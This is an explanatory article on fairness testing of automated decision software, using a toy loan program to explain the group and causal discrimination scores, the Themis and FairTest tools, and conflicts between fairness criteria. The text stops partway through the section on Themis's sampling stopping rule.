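# Fairness testing of decision-making software: measuring group and causal discrimination in automated decisions such as loans

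## What fairness testing is and where it came from

Fairness testing is a branch of software testing. A tester takes a program that makes decisions about people, runs it on many inputs, and checks whether the decisions depend on race, sex, age or another characteristic that should make no difference. *Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 papers by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), defines it as any activity designed to reveal "fairness bugs" by executing code, where a fairness bug is a flaw that makes a system fall short of the fairness conditions it has to meet. Most of this literature is recent, with 89% of the publications appearing in 2019 or later, but the ideas go back to field experiments on landlords and employers in the 1960s and to data-mining research around 2010 on classifiers, which are programs that learn from past examples to sort new cases into categories.

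### A small loan program

Decision software is any program that maps facts about a person to an outcome. In *Fairness Testing*, Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) treat such a program as a mathematical function. The input is a list of values, one for each attribute of the applicant, and the output is true or false. The tester doesn't need to know how the program reaches its output, so the same test works on hand-written rules and on a model learned from past records.

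Angell, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Themis*, a paper about a testing tool of that name, print the code of a toy loan program that makes a convenient example. It takes an applicant's name, age bracket, race, income bracket, savings, employment status and requested loan amount, and it returns "approve" or "deny". The races are invented colours. The rules take up ten lines and come to this:

| Income | Green or orange applicant | Blue or purple applicant |
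|---|---|---|
| $50,000 or less | deny | approve |
| Over $50,000, up to $100,000 | approve | deny |
| Over $100,000 | approve | approve |

This would be an absurd lending policy. The code approves a purple applicant who earns $40,000 and rejects one who earns $80,000, and it ignores savings, employment and the size of the loan. But its flaws are easy to see, which is rarely true of a real lender's system.

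Race is a protected attribute here, meaning a characteristic on which the decision should not depend. An unprotected input can act as a proxy for a protected attribute if it carries information about that attribute. For example, a postcode is a proxy for race in a city where people of different races live in different districts.

One basic question about the loan program is whether groups get different outcomes. If applicants of every race are spread evenly over the three income rows, two thirds of green applicants and two thirds of purple applicants get a loan, so there is no gap between the groups. The other basic question is whether changing only the protected attribute changes the decision. If a green applicant with an income of $80,000 were purple instead, and everything else stayed the same, the approval would become a denial. At $40,000, the same change would turn a denial into an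 approval. So even though the program approves both groups at the same rate, a different race could change the decision for two thirds of all applicants.

A program can also approve groups at different rates even if changing an applicant's race never changes its decision. If its only rule is to approve everyone who earns more than $50,000, and purple applicants earn less on average, a smaller share of them will get loans. Galhotra and colleagues call this difference in approval rates group discrimination. They use the term causal discrimination for cases where changing only an applicant's race changes the decision.

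A program can acquire a rule about race without anyone writing one. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes an employment bureau whose records show companies favouring white men for senior posts. A model trained on those records to predict who gets hired will learn the same preference. Deleting the race column does not always help, because the model can recover much the same information from proxies, which are other columns that correlate with race.

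### Matched applicants

An ordinary software test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the output against the right answer. The source of the right answer is called the test oracle. For a tax calculator, the oracle might be a set of worked examples from the tax office. An oracle for loan decisions is harder to find. Two sensible bankers could disagree about whether a 45-year-old with a steady job, an income of $60,000 and $3,000 in savings should get a $20,000 loan, and a tester may need thousands of such answers.

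Social scientists found a way around this problem long before anyone tested software for bias. Ross describes it in *Paired Testing Methodology*. The researcher matches two testers, one white and one from a minority, on the characteristics that matter to a transaction. Each tester makes the same inquiry under very similar conditions. The researcher then compares the two responses, without having to decide whether either tester deserved the flat or the loan.

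Researchers adopted the method because asking people whether they discriminate reveals little. In England in the late 1960s, W. W. Daniel's research team doubted that interviews would give an accurate picture, so it sent white English, white immigrant and black applicants to look for housing, jobs and other services. In 1969 Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke ran the experiment by post, using written job applications. According to the encyclopedia article *Correspondence Tests*, only the applicant's name signalled ethnic background, with John or Mary Robinson compared with Errol or Eva Gardiner or Santokh Singh. Researchers who use this method also regularly swap the letters between the candidates, so that they do not mistake the effect of a better letter for an effect of race.

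Lenders have been tested in the same way. In 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and Department of Justice sent 50 pairs of testers to 50 bank branches in two counties, one in New York and one in Virginia. CFPB's *Matched-Pair Testing in Small Business Lending Markets* (2024) describes the design. Each pair had one Black and one white tester of the same sex, who visited the same branch on different dates and posed as small business owners seeking finance. The Black tester always had slightly stronger finances, so a bank that considered only finances would have tended to favor the Black tester.

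Bank staff showed interest in an application from 40% of white testers and 23% of Black testers, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases Study on Differential Treatment of Black and White Small Business* (2024). They also mentioned products the tester had not asked about, such as business credit cards, to 59% of Black testers and 39% of white testers. On the study's two other measures, quality of service and the amount of information requested, the aggregate analysis did not find worse treatment of Black testers.

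These are large differences, but the method has limits, which its users acknowledge. Fifty pairs in two counties cannot represent the whole market. All the fictitious owners were well qualified, and the CFPB cites earlier research in which borderline applicants met more discrimination, so the figures may be too low for ordinary borrowers. No two testers are identical, and even when both met the same bank representative, as happened in many of the tests, they did so on different days and perhaps found the representative in a different mood. The organisers also sent only one pair to each branch because they feared that staff would notice the testing.

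Most of these problems go away when the decision-maker is a program. A tester can submit the same application twice with one word changed, and repeat this 10,000 times without raising suspicion. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, one pair with different outcomes is enough to show that the changed word caused the difference.

### Bias as a number

The other root of fairness testing is machine learning. In 2010 Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer published a paper on how to make the predictions of a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model, independent of a sensitive attribute when the model learned from biased decisions. The paper won a Test of Time Award ten years later. According to TU Delft's *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020), the judges thought it was ahead of the current trend in AI fairness. Later researchers took from it a simple measure of bias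 called the Calders-Verwer score, which is the share of one group that gets the good outcome minus the share of the other group that does.

Kamiran and Calders give an example with ten job applicants. Four of the five men and two of the five women succeeded, so the score is 80% minus 40%, or 40 percentage points. They define the score separately for the past decisions in a dataset and for the predictions of a classifier. A bank that finds a gap in its old loan files has learned something about its former loan officers, but it does not yet know what a model built from those files will do. Inspecting the training data is useful for finding causes, but the bank has to run the model to see its decisions, even if it removed the gap from the files before building the model.

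In *FairTest*, Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues (2015) turned this kind of measurement into a tool for programmers. They argued that biased outcomes are a new kind of bug that developers should look for as they look for security holes. FairTest takes records of real users and the outputs the software gave them. The developer marks the protected attributes and any factors that might legitimately explain a difference, and chooses a statistic that suits the data. FairTest then repeatedly splits the users into smaller groups, choosing each split to make the link between the protected attribute and the output as strong as possible. It ranks the worst-affected groups in a bug report.

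FairTest splits the population into subgroups because an overall figure can mislead. In Berkeley's 1973 admissions, women seemed to do worse than men across the university, yet individual departments showed no bias or a bias in women's favour. Tramèr and colleagues also ran FairTest on a model they had built to predict hospital visits. The model was accurate overall, but FairTest showed that its errors fell mostly on elderly patients, especially those with certain existing conditions.

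### Two runs and a comparison

In 2017, Galhotra and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst combined the two lines of work. Their tool, Themis, generates random applicants from a description of the program's valid inputs, called an input schema. It then changes each applicant's protected attributes, runs the program on every version, and counts how often the decision changes.

The comparison replaces the oracle, so nobody has to know whether the 45-year-old should get the $20,000. *Software Fairness* (2023), a set of lecture slides from UMass Amherst, sums this up as "No need for an oracle!" If the program approves the green version of that person and rejects the purple one, race has affected the decision, whichever answer was better.

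The slogan is slightly too optimistic, because a program that turns down every applicant passes this test, however many good borrowers it rejects, since its two outputs always match. Chen and colleagues consider the oracle problem harder in fairness testing than elsewhere, because a tester has to consider several demographic groups at once and some of the many definitions of fairness cannot be satisfied together. The two positions are compatible. Once someone has decided that fairness means "the same answer when only race changes", that definition supplies the oracle. The hard part is choosing the definition, which Themis does not do.

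Researchers had also experimented on software before 2017. Some had fed fake user profiles to websites, and a tool called AdFisher recorded how Google's ads changed with a user's settings and browsing history. Galhotra and colleagues could claim to be the first to automatically generate whole test suites that measure how often a protected attribute changes a decision. They contrast this with FairTest, which they say relies on "manually written tests", an odd description of a tool that analyses records of real users. The more important difference is that FairTest finds associations in past data, while Themis changes the software's inputs and records the resulting decisions.

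Tramèr and colleagues had raised an objection to invented applicants two years earlier. The office retailer Staples offered lower online prices to customers within about 20 miles of a rival's store. Its algorithm did not use income, but poorer customers tended to live farther from those stores and so paid more. Tramèr and colleagues point out that invented profiles of rich and poor customers would not expose this unless the experimenter had built the link between income and location into them. Galhotra and colleagues object that realistic data can hide discrimination against people who are rare in it. Both objections seem right. A tester needs a realistic population to detect a gap like the one at Staples, but may have to invent applicants to see how a program would treat unusual ones.

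Testing also differs from formal verification, which tries to prove that a program meets a fairness condition on every input the proof covers. Twenty yes-or-no attributes make more than a million distinct applicants, so a tester normally has to sample. If two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute get different outcomes, the program discriminates against somebody. Finding no difference in ten thousand such pairs makes widespread discrimination unlikely but does not rule out a rare case. Angell and colleagues regard verification as a complement to testing.

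### Which dependence is wrong

Galhotra and colleagues define "discrimination" as any dependence of an output on an input. They say it is "not necessarily bad", since a program that looks for cats in photographs ought to discriminate between cats and dogs. When Angell and colleagues ran Themis on their toy loan program, it flagged income as well as race, and they note that a lender may well want decisions to depend on income. Themis cannot determine which dependences are faults, so a person has to choose the attributes to test and judge the results.

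Predictive accuracy does not settle that choice either. Kamiran and Calders imagine a bank that wants to know whether an applicant's family could help with the mortgage if the applicant lost a job. The bank cannot observe this, but in their example it correlates with ethnicity. Using ethnicity as a stand-in would make the bank's risk model more accurate and increase its profit, but they still call the practice ethically and legally unacceptable.

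## Choosing a measure: gaps between groups and decisions that flip

After deciding that race should not affect a loan, a tester has to choose what to measure. Galhotra and colleagues define one score for group discrimination, the gap in approval rates between groups, and another for causal discrimination, the share of applicants whose decision flips when only their race is changed. Other researchers count a lender's mistakes instead, which requires knowing who would have repaid.

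### The gap between groups

To get the group discrimination score for one attribute, a tester sorts all possible inputs by their value of that attribute, works out the share of each group that the program approves, and subtracts the lowest share from the highest. If the attribute has m values, and p₁ to pₘ are the approval rates of the m groups, then

group score = max(p₁, …, pₘ) − min(p₁, …, pₘ)

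A program that approves 65% of purple applicants and 23% of green ones has a score of 0.42, or 42 percentage points. With only two groups, this score is the absolute value of the Calders-Verwer score.

When a tester checks several attributes together, every combination of their values counts as a group. If race and age have two values each, there are four groups, one of which might be purple applicants over 40. Checking combinations can expose a gap that neither attribute shows alone. UMass' *Testing Software for Fairness* (2018), a set of lecture slides, describes a lender that approves all green applicants and rejects all purple ones in Europe, and does the reverse in Asia. If half the applicants of each colour live on each continent, the lender approves half of each colour, so the score for race is 0, but the score for race and continent together is 100 points.

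Galhotra and colleagues prove that adding an attribute never lowers the score. If a tester splits a group into smaller ones, the smaller groups' approval rates average out to the original group's rate, so at least one must be at least as high as that rate and at least one must be at least as low.

The toy loan program rejects green and orange applicants in the lowest income band, and blue and purple applicants in the middle one. If the three bands are equally common among applicants of every race, the group score for race is 0. For income, the program approves half of the lowest band, half of the middle band and all of the top band, so the score is 50 points. Angell and colleagues got 50.4 points when they ran Themis, which estimates the scores from a sample of inputs. Race and income together make twelve groups. The program approves everyone in some and nobody in the others, so the score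 is 100 points.

The score compares only the groups with the highest and lowest approval rates. Four races with approval rates of 60%, 60%, 60% and 20% get the same score as four races with 60%, 40%, 40% and 20%, although the harm in the first case falls on one race. Galhotra and colleagues mention the standard deviation of the rates as an alternative. The score is also a difference, not a ratio like the one used in the "80% rule" in US law, so approval rates of 10% and 5% get the same score as rates of 90% and 85%.

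### Decisions that flip

The causal discrimination score is the share of inputs for which changing only the protected attributes can flip the decision. Angell and colleagues instead group all versions of one applicant, with the same name, income, savings and so on but every possible race, into an equivalence class, and define the score as the share of classes that contain both an approval and a denial. The two definitions give the same number over the full set of inputs, because every class has the same number of versions, and every version in a class with both decisions has a counterpart that gets the opposite decision.

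For the loan program with equally common income bands, the causal score for race is two thirds, or 66.7%, and Themis estimated 66.9%.

Both scores change with the mix of incomes. The table assumes that every race has the same mix:

| Share in lowest / middle / top band | Green applicants approved | Purple applicants approved | Group score for race | Causal score for race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% / 33% / 33% | 67% | 67% | 0 points | 67% |
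| 20% / 50% / 30% | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 70% |
| 50% / 20% / 30% | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 70% |
| 0% / 70% / 30% | 100% | 30% | 70 points | 70% |

From the second row to the third, the advantage shifts from green to purple applicants, but neither score changes. The approval rates are therefore needed to tell which group is worse off.

The causal score also depends on which values the tester includes. The program treats green and orange applicants identically, so a tester who listed only those two races would get a causal score of 0. With a longer list, an applicant counts if the decision changes between any two of the races. The causal score for income is 100%, because every applicant, whatever their race, could get the opposite decision at some other income.

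Random behaviour in a program makes the causal score harder to interpret. Galhotra and colleagues describe a lender that approves the 30% of green applicants with the most savings and a random 30% of purple applicants. The group score is 0, although the lender treats the two groups differently. Suppose the random decision for each purple applicant stays the same every time the program runs. If we compare a green and a purple version of each applicant, only the green version is approved in 21% of cases (30% × 70%), and only the purple version in another 21% (70% × 30%). The causal score is therefore 42%.

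Even if the lender held the same lottery for everybody and drew a new lot each time, 42% of the pairs would differ by chance, so these differences alone don't show discrimination. To test a program with random behaviour, a tester has to run each version many times and compare the chances of approval.

So far every output has been a yes or a no. For a program that sets an interest rate, Galhotra and colleagues suggest using a function, supplied by a domain expert, that measures how far apart two outputs are. *FairSHAP* (2025), a paper about adjusting training data to make models fairer, uses a similar measure for a single person, called "discriminative risk", which is the size of the change in a model's output when only the protected attribute changes. If the model outputs a probability of repayment, this measure would register a drop from 0.70 to 0.55 even if the bank approved the applicant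 in both cases.

### Which applicants count

A bank may care only about the kind of people who apply to it. Galhotra and colleagues call either score apparent discrimination when a tester measures it on a chosen part of the inputs. The tester can define that part with an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use. The last three rows of the table are examples, because they replace the equal spread of incomes with a particular one.

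The choice of which customers to measure can hide discrimination. If every customer of a private bank earns more than $100,000, the loan program approves all of them and both apparent scores are 0, but the rule about race is still in the code. It would affect decisions once the bank opened a branch for customers with lower incomes.

The definition of the apparent causal score, read literally, requires both the original and the altered applicant to belong to the chosen population. A list of a thousand real customers may contain no two people who differ only in race, and then the score is 0 for any program. A tester gets a more useful number by taking the original applicants from the list and allowing any valid input as the altered version.

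### Why the gap cannot exceed the flips

In every row of the table, the group score is no larger than the causal score, because flips in opposite directions cancel in the group score but all count toward the causal score. In this program, the rule about race helps green applicants in the middle band and hurts them in the lowest band. The difference between the two approval rates is therefore the middle share minus the lowest share, while the causal score is the sum of the two shares.

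The same argument works for any program, provided that all groups have the same mix of unprotected attributes. Let x stand for everything about an applicant except the protected attributes, and let w(x) be the share of applicants with those characteristics. Let S(a, x) be 1 if the program approves the version of x that belongs to group a, and 0 if it denies it. The approval rate of group a is the sum of w(x) · S(a, x) over all x. If a is the group with the highest approval rate and b the group with the lowest, then

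group score = Σ w(x) · [S(a, x) − S(b, x)]

The bracket is 0 where both versions get the same decision and 1 or −1 where the decision flips, so the sum cannot exceed the share of applicants whose decision flips between a and b. That share cannot exceed the causal score, which counts flips between any two groups. The two scores are equal if every flip favours a over b and no other flips occur, as in the last row of the table.

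Galhotra and colleagues state this as a theorem, with a shorter and looser proof. They count every possible input equally, so each group automatically has the same mix. Angell and colleagues later write that causal discrimination "always exceeds" group discrimination, which is slightly too strong because the two can be equal.

Estimated scores can also break the rule. For one classifier in the 2017 paper, the group score for gender is 8.9% and the causal score is 7.2%. The theorem rules this out for exact scores, so sampling error probably explains it.

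### When incomes differ between groups

The proof fails if w(x) differs between groups, as it usually does in real populations. If 70% of one group and 40% of the other are above the income cutoff, the rule that looks only at income has a gap of 30 points and a causal score of 0. Any program that does not take race as an input has a causal score of 0 for race, whatever its approval rates, so a lender can achieve that score just by deleting the race column.

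One real example is Amazon's choice of US areas for free same-day delivery in 2016. Galhotra and colleagues report that its software did not explicitly consider race, but made decisions that correlated with race and excluded minority neighbourhoods. A causal test for race would not have detected this, because the software had no race input to change. After politicians and residents in Massachusetts, New York and Illinois protested, the company reversed course within days.

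If the groups have different mixes, w_a(x) and w_b(x), the gap in approval rates has two parts:

gap = Σ w_a(x) · [S(a, x) − S(b, x)] + Σ [w_a(x) − w_b(x)] · S(b, x)

The first sum comes from decisions that flip, and the second from differences between the applicants. Suppose green applicants in the toy program have incomes in the proportions 20/50/30 and purple applicants in the proportions 60/10/30. The program approves 80% of green applicants and 90% of purple ones. Race flips the decision for 70% of each group, but an auditor who saw only the approval rates might report a modest disadvantage for green applicants. At green applicants' incomes, being green rather than purple raises their approval rate by 30 points, and the difference in incomes lowers it by 40.

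The split depends on whose incomes the auditor uses. At purple applicants' incomes, being green subtracts 50 points, and the difference in incomes adds 40. Both calculations give the same gap of 10 points, but one shows the rule helping green applicants and the other shows it harming them. Counting flips avoids this problem because one person's gain doesn't cancel another's loss.

A simpler way to deal with different incomes is to compare people whose incomes are similar. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) includes a criterion that compares members of different groups who share chosen characteristics. Under the income-only rule, the 30-point gap disappears if the tester compares people on the same side of the line. In the toy program with equally common bands, the overall gap is 0, but the lowest and middle bands each have a gap of 100 points. The comparison can therefore remove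 a gap that income explains or reveal gaps that cancel out in the overall score, but somebody has to choose the characteristics. If a tester compares only people with the same postcode, a gap that the lender produced by using postcodes will disappear too.

Experiments with trained models also show that good results on one kind of measure don't guarantee good results on the other. *FairSHAP* compares its method with CorrelationRemover, a tool that adjusts the other columns of a dataset to remove their correlation with the protected one. CorrelationRemover did well on the measure of flips but substantially worse than FairSHAP's method on the gap in approval rates.

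### Counting mistakes

Neither score measures whether a decision was a good one. A bank could approve 60% of each group by choosing the best applicants from one and the worst from the other. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a malicious version, where an organisation keeps approval rates equal but deliberately selects unqualified members of one group so that their failure will justify discrimination later.

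Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, propose comparing people who turn out the same way. They define two criteria, which for a loan come to this:

- Equal opportunity: among people who would repay, the same share of each group gets a loan.
- Equalized odds: equal opportunity holds, and among people who would default, the same share of each group gets a loan.

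The share of repayers who get a loan is the true positive rate, and the share of defaulters who get one is the false positive rate. In symbols, with A for the group, Y = 1 for repayment and Ŷ = 1 for approval, equalized odds requires that

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y)

for both y = 1 and y = 0. Equal opportunity requires it only for y = 1.

Suppose 80% of one group and 60% of another would repay, and a bank uses a perfect predictor to approve exactly those people. Equalized odds holds, because every repayer in both groups gets a loan and no defaulter does, but the approval rates differ by 20 points. To close that gap, the bank would have to turn down a quarter of the good borrowers in the first group, lend to half of the defaulters in the second, or combine the two. Hardt and colleagues consider this a serious flaw in using equal approval rates as a criterion, since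 a perfect prediction can hardly be discriminatory. Their argument is persuasive if repayment is itself a fair standard. But if one group defaults more often because lenders have charged it higher interest, a perfect predictor will reproduce that unfairness in its approvals.

Themis cannot measure error rates because it generates its applicants, and nobody can know whether a made-up applicant would have repaid. Real lenders have a related problem, because they learn about repayment only for the people they lent to. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) gives the example of a consumer lender whose data show whether an applicant defaulted within five months, but only for funded applications.

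According to *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of consumer credit, a common solution is to drop the rejected applicants. This leaves out good borrowers whom the bank turned away, the people who matter most in a fairness test. The study instead uses whether rejected mortgage applicants fell behind on any other credit in the next 24 months, a measure available for nearly all of them. Rejected applicants fell behind more often than approved ones. This is a sensible substitute for mortgage repayment, though a person who misses a credit card payment might still have paid the mortgage.

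### What equal error rates cost

Hardt and colleagues tried the criteria on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. The data also recorded each person's race and whether they later fell at least 90 days behind on any debt. The researchers imagined a lender who profits from customers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, and worked out the most profitable cut-off scores under each rule. Profit was highest when the lender chose a separate cut-off for each race with no fairness constraint.

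| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same cut-off for every race | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates | 69.8% |

With one cut-off for everybody, Black people who would not have defaulted found it much harder to get a loan than others who would not have defaulted, whereas equal approval rates made it easier for them. The profits are illustrative because they assume too high a default rate. At the usual cut-off for prime loans, 18% of people defaulted on some account, but only about 2% would default on an individual new loan. The calculation uses the higher figure because it shows the differences between the criteria better.

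Only the shared cut-off has a causal score of 0 in this example. Under the other rules, an applicant whose credit score lies between the cut-offs for two races would get a different decision if they belonged to the other race. A lender who adjusts cut-offs by race to equalize error rates will therefore fail a flip test. The adjustment may be defensible, but a tester should know about it before reporting the flips as a bug.

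Hardt and colleagues also show that an auditor cannot determine how a score works from its error rates. They imagine two lenders. One adds race to a measure of the applicant's finances, because race helps predict repayment. The other uses only wealth, which differs between the races. With suitably chosen numbers, both lenders produce identical statistics for race, credit score and repayment, so no test based on those three can tell them apart.

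An experiment can show whether a lender uses race to score applications. A tester changes the race on an application, leaves the rest alone, and checks whether the score changes. This test fails if the lender uses a stand-in for race, such as the language an applicant speaks at home, because changing only the race field leaves the stand-in the same.

### Measures that conflict

The perfect predictor with a 20-point gap is one case of a general conflict. Let r be the share of a group that would repay, known as its base rate. Let T be the share of repayers who get a loan and F the share of defaulters who get one. The group's approval rate is r · T + (1 − r) · F. If T and F are the same in two groups, as equalized odds requires, then

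gap in approval rates = (r₁ − r₂) · (T − F)

With base rates of 80% and 60%, a lender who approves 90% of repayers and 20% of defaulters has an approval gap of 14 percentage points. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or if T equals F, in which case a defaulter is as likely to get a loan as a repayer. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, reach the same conclusion and give a made-up mortgage example in which a third of 6,000 experienced workers and a tenth of 2,000 young workers repaid on time. A model that selects 30% of the repayers and 30% of the non-repayers in each group satisfies both criteria, but it is useless to the bank because it does no better than choosing at random.

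Another reasonable demand is that an approval should mean the same thing in every group, so that the same share of approved borrowers repay. This is predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that it conflicts with equal error rates. In the terms of the loan example, if V is the share of approved borrowers who repay, her formula becomes

F = r / (1 − r) · (1 − V) / V · T

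If V and T are the same in both groups but r is not, F has to differ. Here is a lender with V and T both at 90%:

| Per 100 applicants | Group with 80% repayment | Group with 60% repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers who get a loan | 72 of 80 | 54 of 60 |
| Defaulters who get a loan | 8 of 20 | 6 of 40 |
| Share of approved borrowers who repay | 90% | 90% |
| Share of defaulters who get a loan | 40% | 15% |

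A bad risk in the first group is more than twice as likely to get a loan as a bad risk in the second. Yet good borrowers are equally likely to get a loan in both groups, and the bank's loans perform equally well in both.

Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool US courts use to assess whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races. Both were right about the numbers. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so an imperfect tool could not have met both standards.

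*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that express a probability. The first condition is calibration, which means, for example, that in each group, 70% of the people given a 70% chance of repaying do repay. The other two conditions are that repayers have the same average score in both groups, and that defaulters do too. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

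*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) credits Barocas and colleagues with showing that any two of equal approval rates, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible when base rates differ. It also considers every finite checklist of such criteria. The exceptions are extreme cases such as the perfect predictor and the lottery. A lender may still be able to reduce a large gap, but it cannot remove every kind of gap at once.

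### Similar people, similar outcomes

Dwork and colleagues begin with individuals instead of groups. Their principle is that a program should treat two people similarly if they are similar for the purpose of the decision. To make this exact, they assume a distance d(x, y) between any two people, and they let a program give each person a probability of each outcome. The program is fair if, for every pair x and y,

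D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) is the set of probabilities that the program gives to person x, and D measures how different two of these sets are. For a loan, D can be the difference between two applicants' chances of approval. If the applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

An ordinary cut-off fails this test. Applicants with $50,000 and $50,001 are very close by any sensible measure of distance, but a cut-off between those amounts rejects one and guarantees the other a loan. To pass the test, the program must raise the chance of approval gradually, which means deciding borderline cases partly at random, and most banks would be reluctant to explain that to a customer.

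The causal criterion is a special case of this condition. If the distance is 0 for two people who differ only in race and 1 for every other pair, the condition requires identical treatment of the first kind of pair and places no limit on other pairs. Chen and colleagues likewise note in their survey that causal fairness corresponds to the principle of Dwork and colleagues when similarity is based on non-sensitive attributes. They also describe counterfactual fairness, which involves changing race along with any other attributes it has influenced.

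The wider principle also compares people who are close but not identical. Themis never compares a green applicant with an income of $60,000 to a purple applicant with $61,000. To use the wider principle, somebody has to supply the distances between people. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might do so, in public and subject to revision, and they admit that obtaining the distances is among the hardest parts of their approach. Galhotra and colleagues rightly count the need for an expert as a disadvantage. But a causal test also depends on a judgment about who is similar, because it treats two applicants as comparable only if every unprotected field matches.

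A program that treats similar people similarly can still approve two groups at different rates. Dwork and colleagues prove that, if no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest gap such a program can produce is the "Earthmover distance" between the groups, which is the least total movement needed to turn one group's distribution into the other's. In the example where 70% of one group and 40% of the other are above the income line, suppose two people are 0 apart if they are on the same side of the line and 1 apart otherwise. Matching the groups means moving 30% of one group a distance of 1, so the Earthmover distance is 0.3 and the gap can be up to 30 percentage points.

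They also show how a lender could exploit this with two loan advertisements. In their example, a minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members have low credit scores, compared with 10% of the majority. The lender shows an attractive offer to people with high scores and a less generous one to people with low scores. This seems fair because it treats people with similar credit alike. The lender then replaces the less generous offer with a hostile message. It still treats people with similar scores alike, but it drives away nine tenths of the minority and only one tenth of the majority. Comparing outcomes between the groups would reveal this immediately.

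### What each measure suits and needs

| Measure | Suitable for | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Group score | Finding unequal outcomes, whatever their cause | Decisions, group membership and a realistic mix of applicants |
| Causal score | Finding direct use of a protected attribute | A program to run on altered inputs, and a list of valid inputs |
| Equal opportunity | Checking whether good borrowers have the same chance of a loan | Decisions, group membership and repayment outcomes, including estimates for rejected applicants |
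| Equalized odds | Checking the treatment of both good and bad risks | The same as for equal opportunity |
| Predictive parity | Checking whether approved borrowers repay equally often | Group membership and repayment outcomes for approved applicants |
| Similar people, similar outcomes | Decisions where people can agree on who is similar | A distance between applicants, and each applicant's chance of approval |

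People choose measures partly by whether they require data on outcomes. Bargh and colleagues note that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted equal approval rates, which require no record of who was creditworthy. They recommend checking whether base rates differ between groups before relying on that criterion. A bank can do this roughly from its past loans, although it doesn't know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

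A bank can measure both scores before it puts a new loan program into use, because neither requires knowing who repaid. The causal score shows whether changing only an applicant's race can change the decision, even for unusual applicants. The group score, measured on a realistic mix of applicants, shows how much approval rates would differ between groups of the bank's customers. If the causal score is 0 but the gap is 30 points, the bank should next look at the inputs that differ between the groups and ask whether there is a good reason for each to affect the decision.

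## Running Themis: input schema, sampling and pruning

Themis estimates both discrimination scores by running a program on made-up applicants. The user describes the program's inputs, chooses which attributes to vary and sets how precise the result has to be. The procedure is short enough to follow by hand, which is useful because the confidence Themis reports for a score can be higher than its tests justify.

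### What the user supplies

Angell and colleagues describe version 2.0, a standalone application written in Python. A causal test of the toy loan program for race could use these settings:

| Setting | Example |
|---|---|
| Executable | The path to the loan program |
| Input schema | Race: green, orange, blue, purple. Income: three brackets. And so on for every input |
| Score | Causal |
| Attributes to test | Race |
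| Error bound | 0.05, or 5 percentage points |
| Confidence | 99% |
| Threshold | 20% |

The user can enter the schema on screen or load it from a configuration file. Themis picks a value for each unprotected characteristic at random, with equal probability for every value listed. About a third of the applicants it generates will therefore fall in each income bracket, even if hardly any real customers earn more than $100,000.

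With this error bound and confidence level, the user is asking for an estimate that would land within 5 points of the true score in 99 out of 100 repeated runs. The threshold is the highest score the user will accept, and it doesn't affect how Themis measures an individual score.

Angell and colleagues used a 20% threshold in their demonstration. Themis reported that income's group score exceeded this, because the program approved 49.6% of applicants in the middle income bracket and everyone in the top one. For the causal score, Themis also lists applicants whose decisions flipped. In one example, an orange man in the middle bracket gets a loan, but an otherwise identical blue applicant does not. A programmer can trace both runs through the code and look for the line where they diverge.

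Themis has three modes. In the first, it scores attributes that the user names. In the second, it searches for every set of attributes whose score exceeds the threshold, which helps if nobody knows what the program depends on. In the third, the user supplies a test suite or an operational profile, and Themis computes the apparent scores for those applicants. It gives no confidence level in this mode because the quality of the result depends on the user's choice of applicants. Galhotra and colleagues did not evaluate this mode directly.

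### How Themis computes a score

Tests for different scores and different attributes often need the program's decision on the same applicant. Themis stores each decision in a cache so that it doesn't have to run the program twice:

```
decision(applicant):
    if the cache has no answer for this applicant:
        run the program and store its answer
    return the stored answer
```

The cache saves time if the program is slow, but it is only valid if the same applicant always gets the same answer. If a lender approves some people by lottery, the cache stores only the first result for each applicant, so Themis cannot measure anyone's chance of approval. The user would have to bypass the cache to test such a lender.

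For the group score, Themis estimates one approval rate per group:

```
for each combination of values of the chosen attributes:
    repeat until the stopping rule holds or the sample reaches its maximum:
        make a random applicant with those values
        count the applicant, and count an approval if there is one
    rate = approvals / applicants
group score = highest rate - lowest rate
```

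For the causal score, it makes one sample of applicants and varies each of them:

```
repeat until the stopping rule holds or the sample reaches its maximum:
    make a random applicant and count it
    for each other version that differs only in the chosen attributes:
        if its decision differs from the original applicant's:
            count a flip and go on to the next applicant
causal score = flips / applicants
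```

With four races, the causal test runs the program two to four times for each applicant. A green applicant in the toy program's middle bracket needs only one comparison if Themis tries the blue or purple version first. If it tries the orange version first, it needs a second comparison, because the program treats green and orange people alike. An applicant in the top bracket always takes four runs, because race does not affect the decision there.

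### When the sampling stops

Testing every possible applicant is rarely practical, so Themis keeps adding random ones until the estimate seems precise enough. Let p be the share of flips so far (or of approvals, for the group score), and let r be the number of applicants in the sample. Themis stops when

z · √(p(1 − p)/r) < error bound

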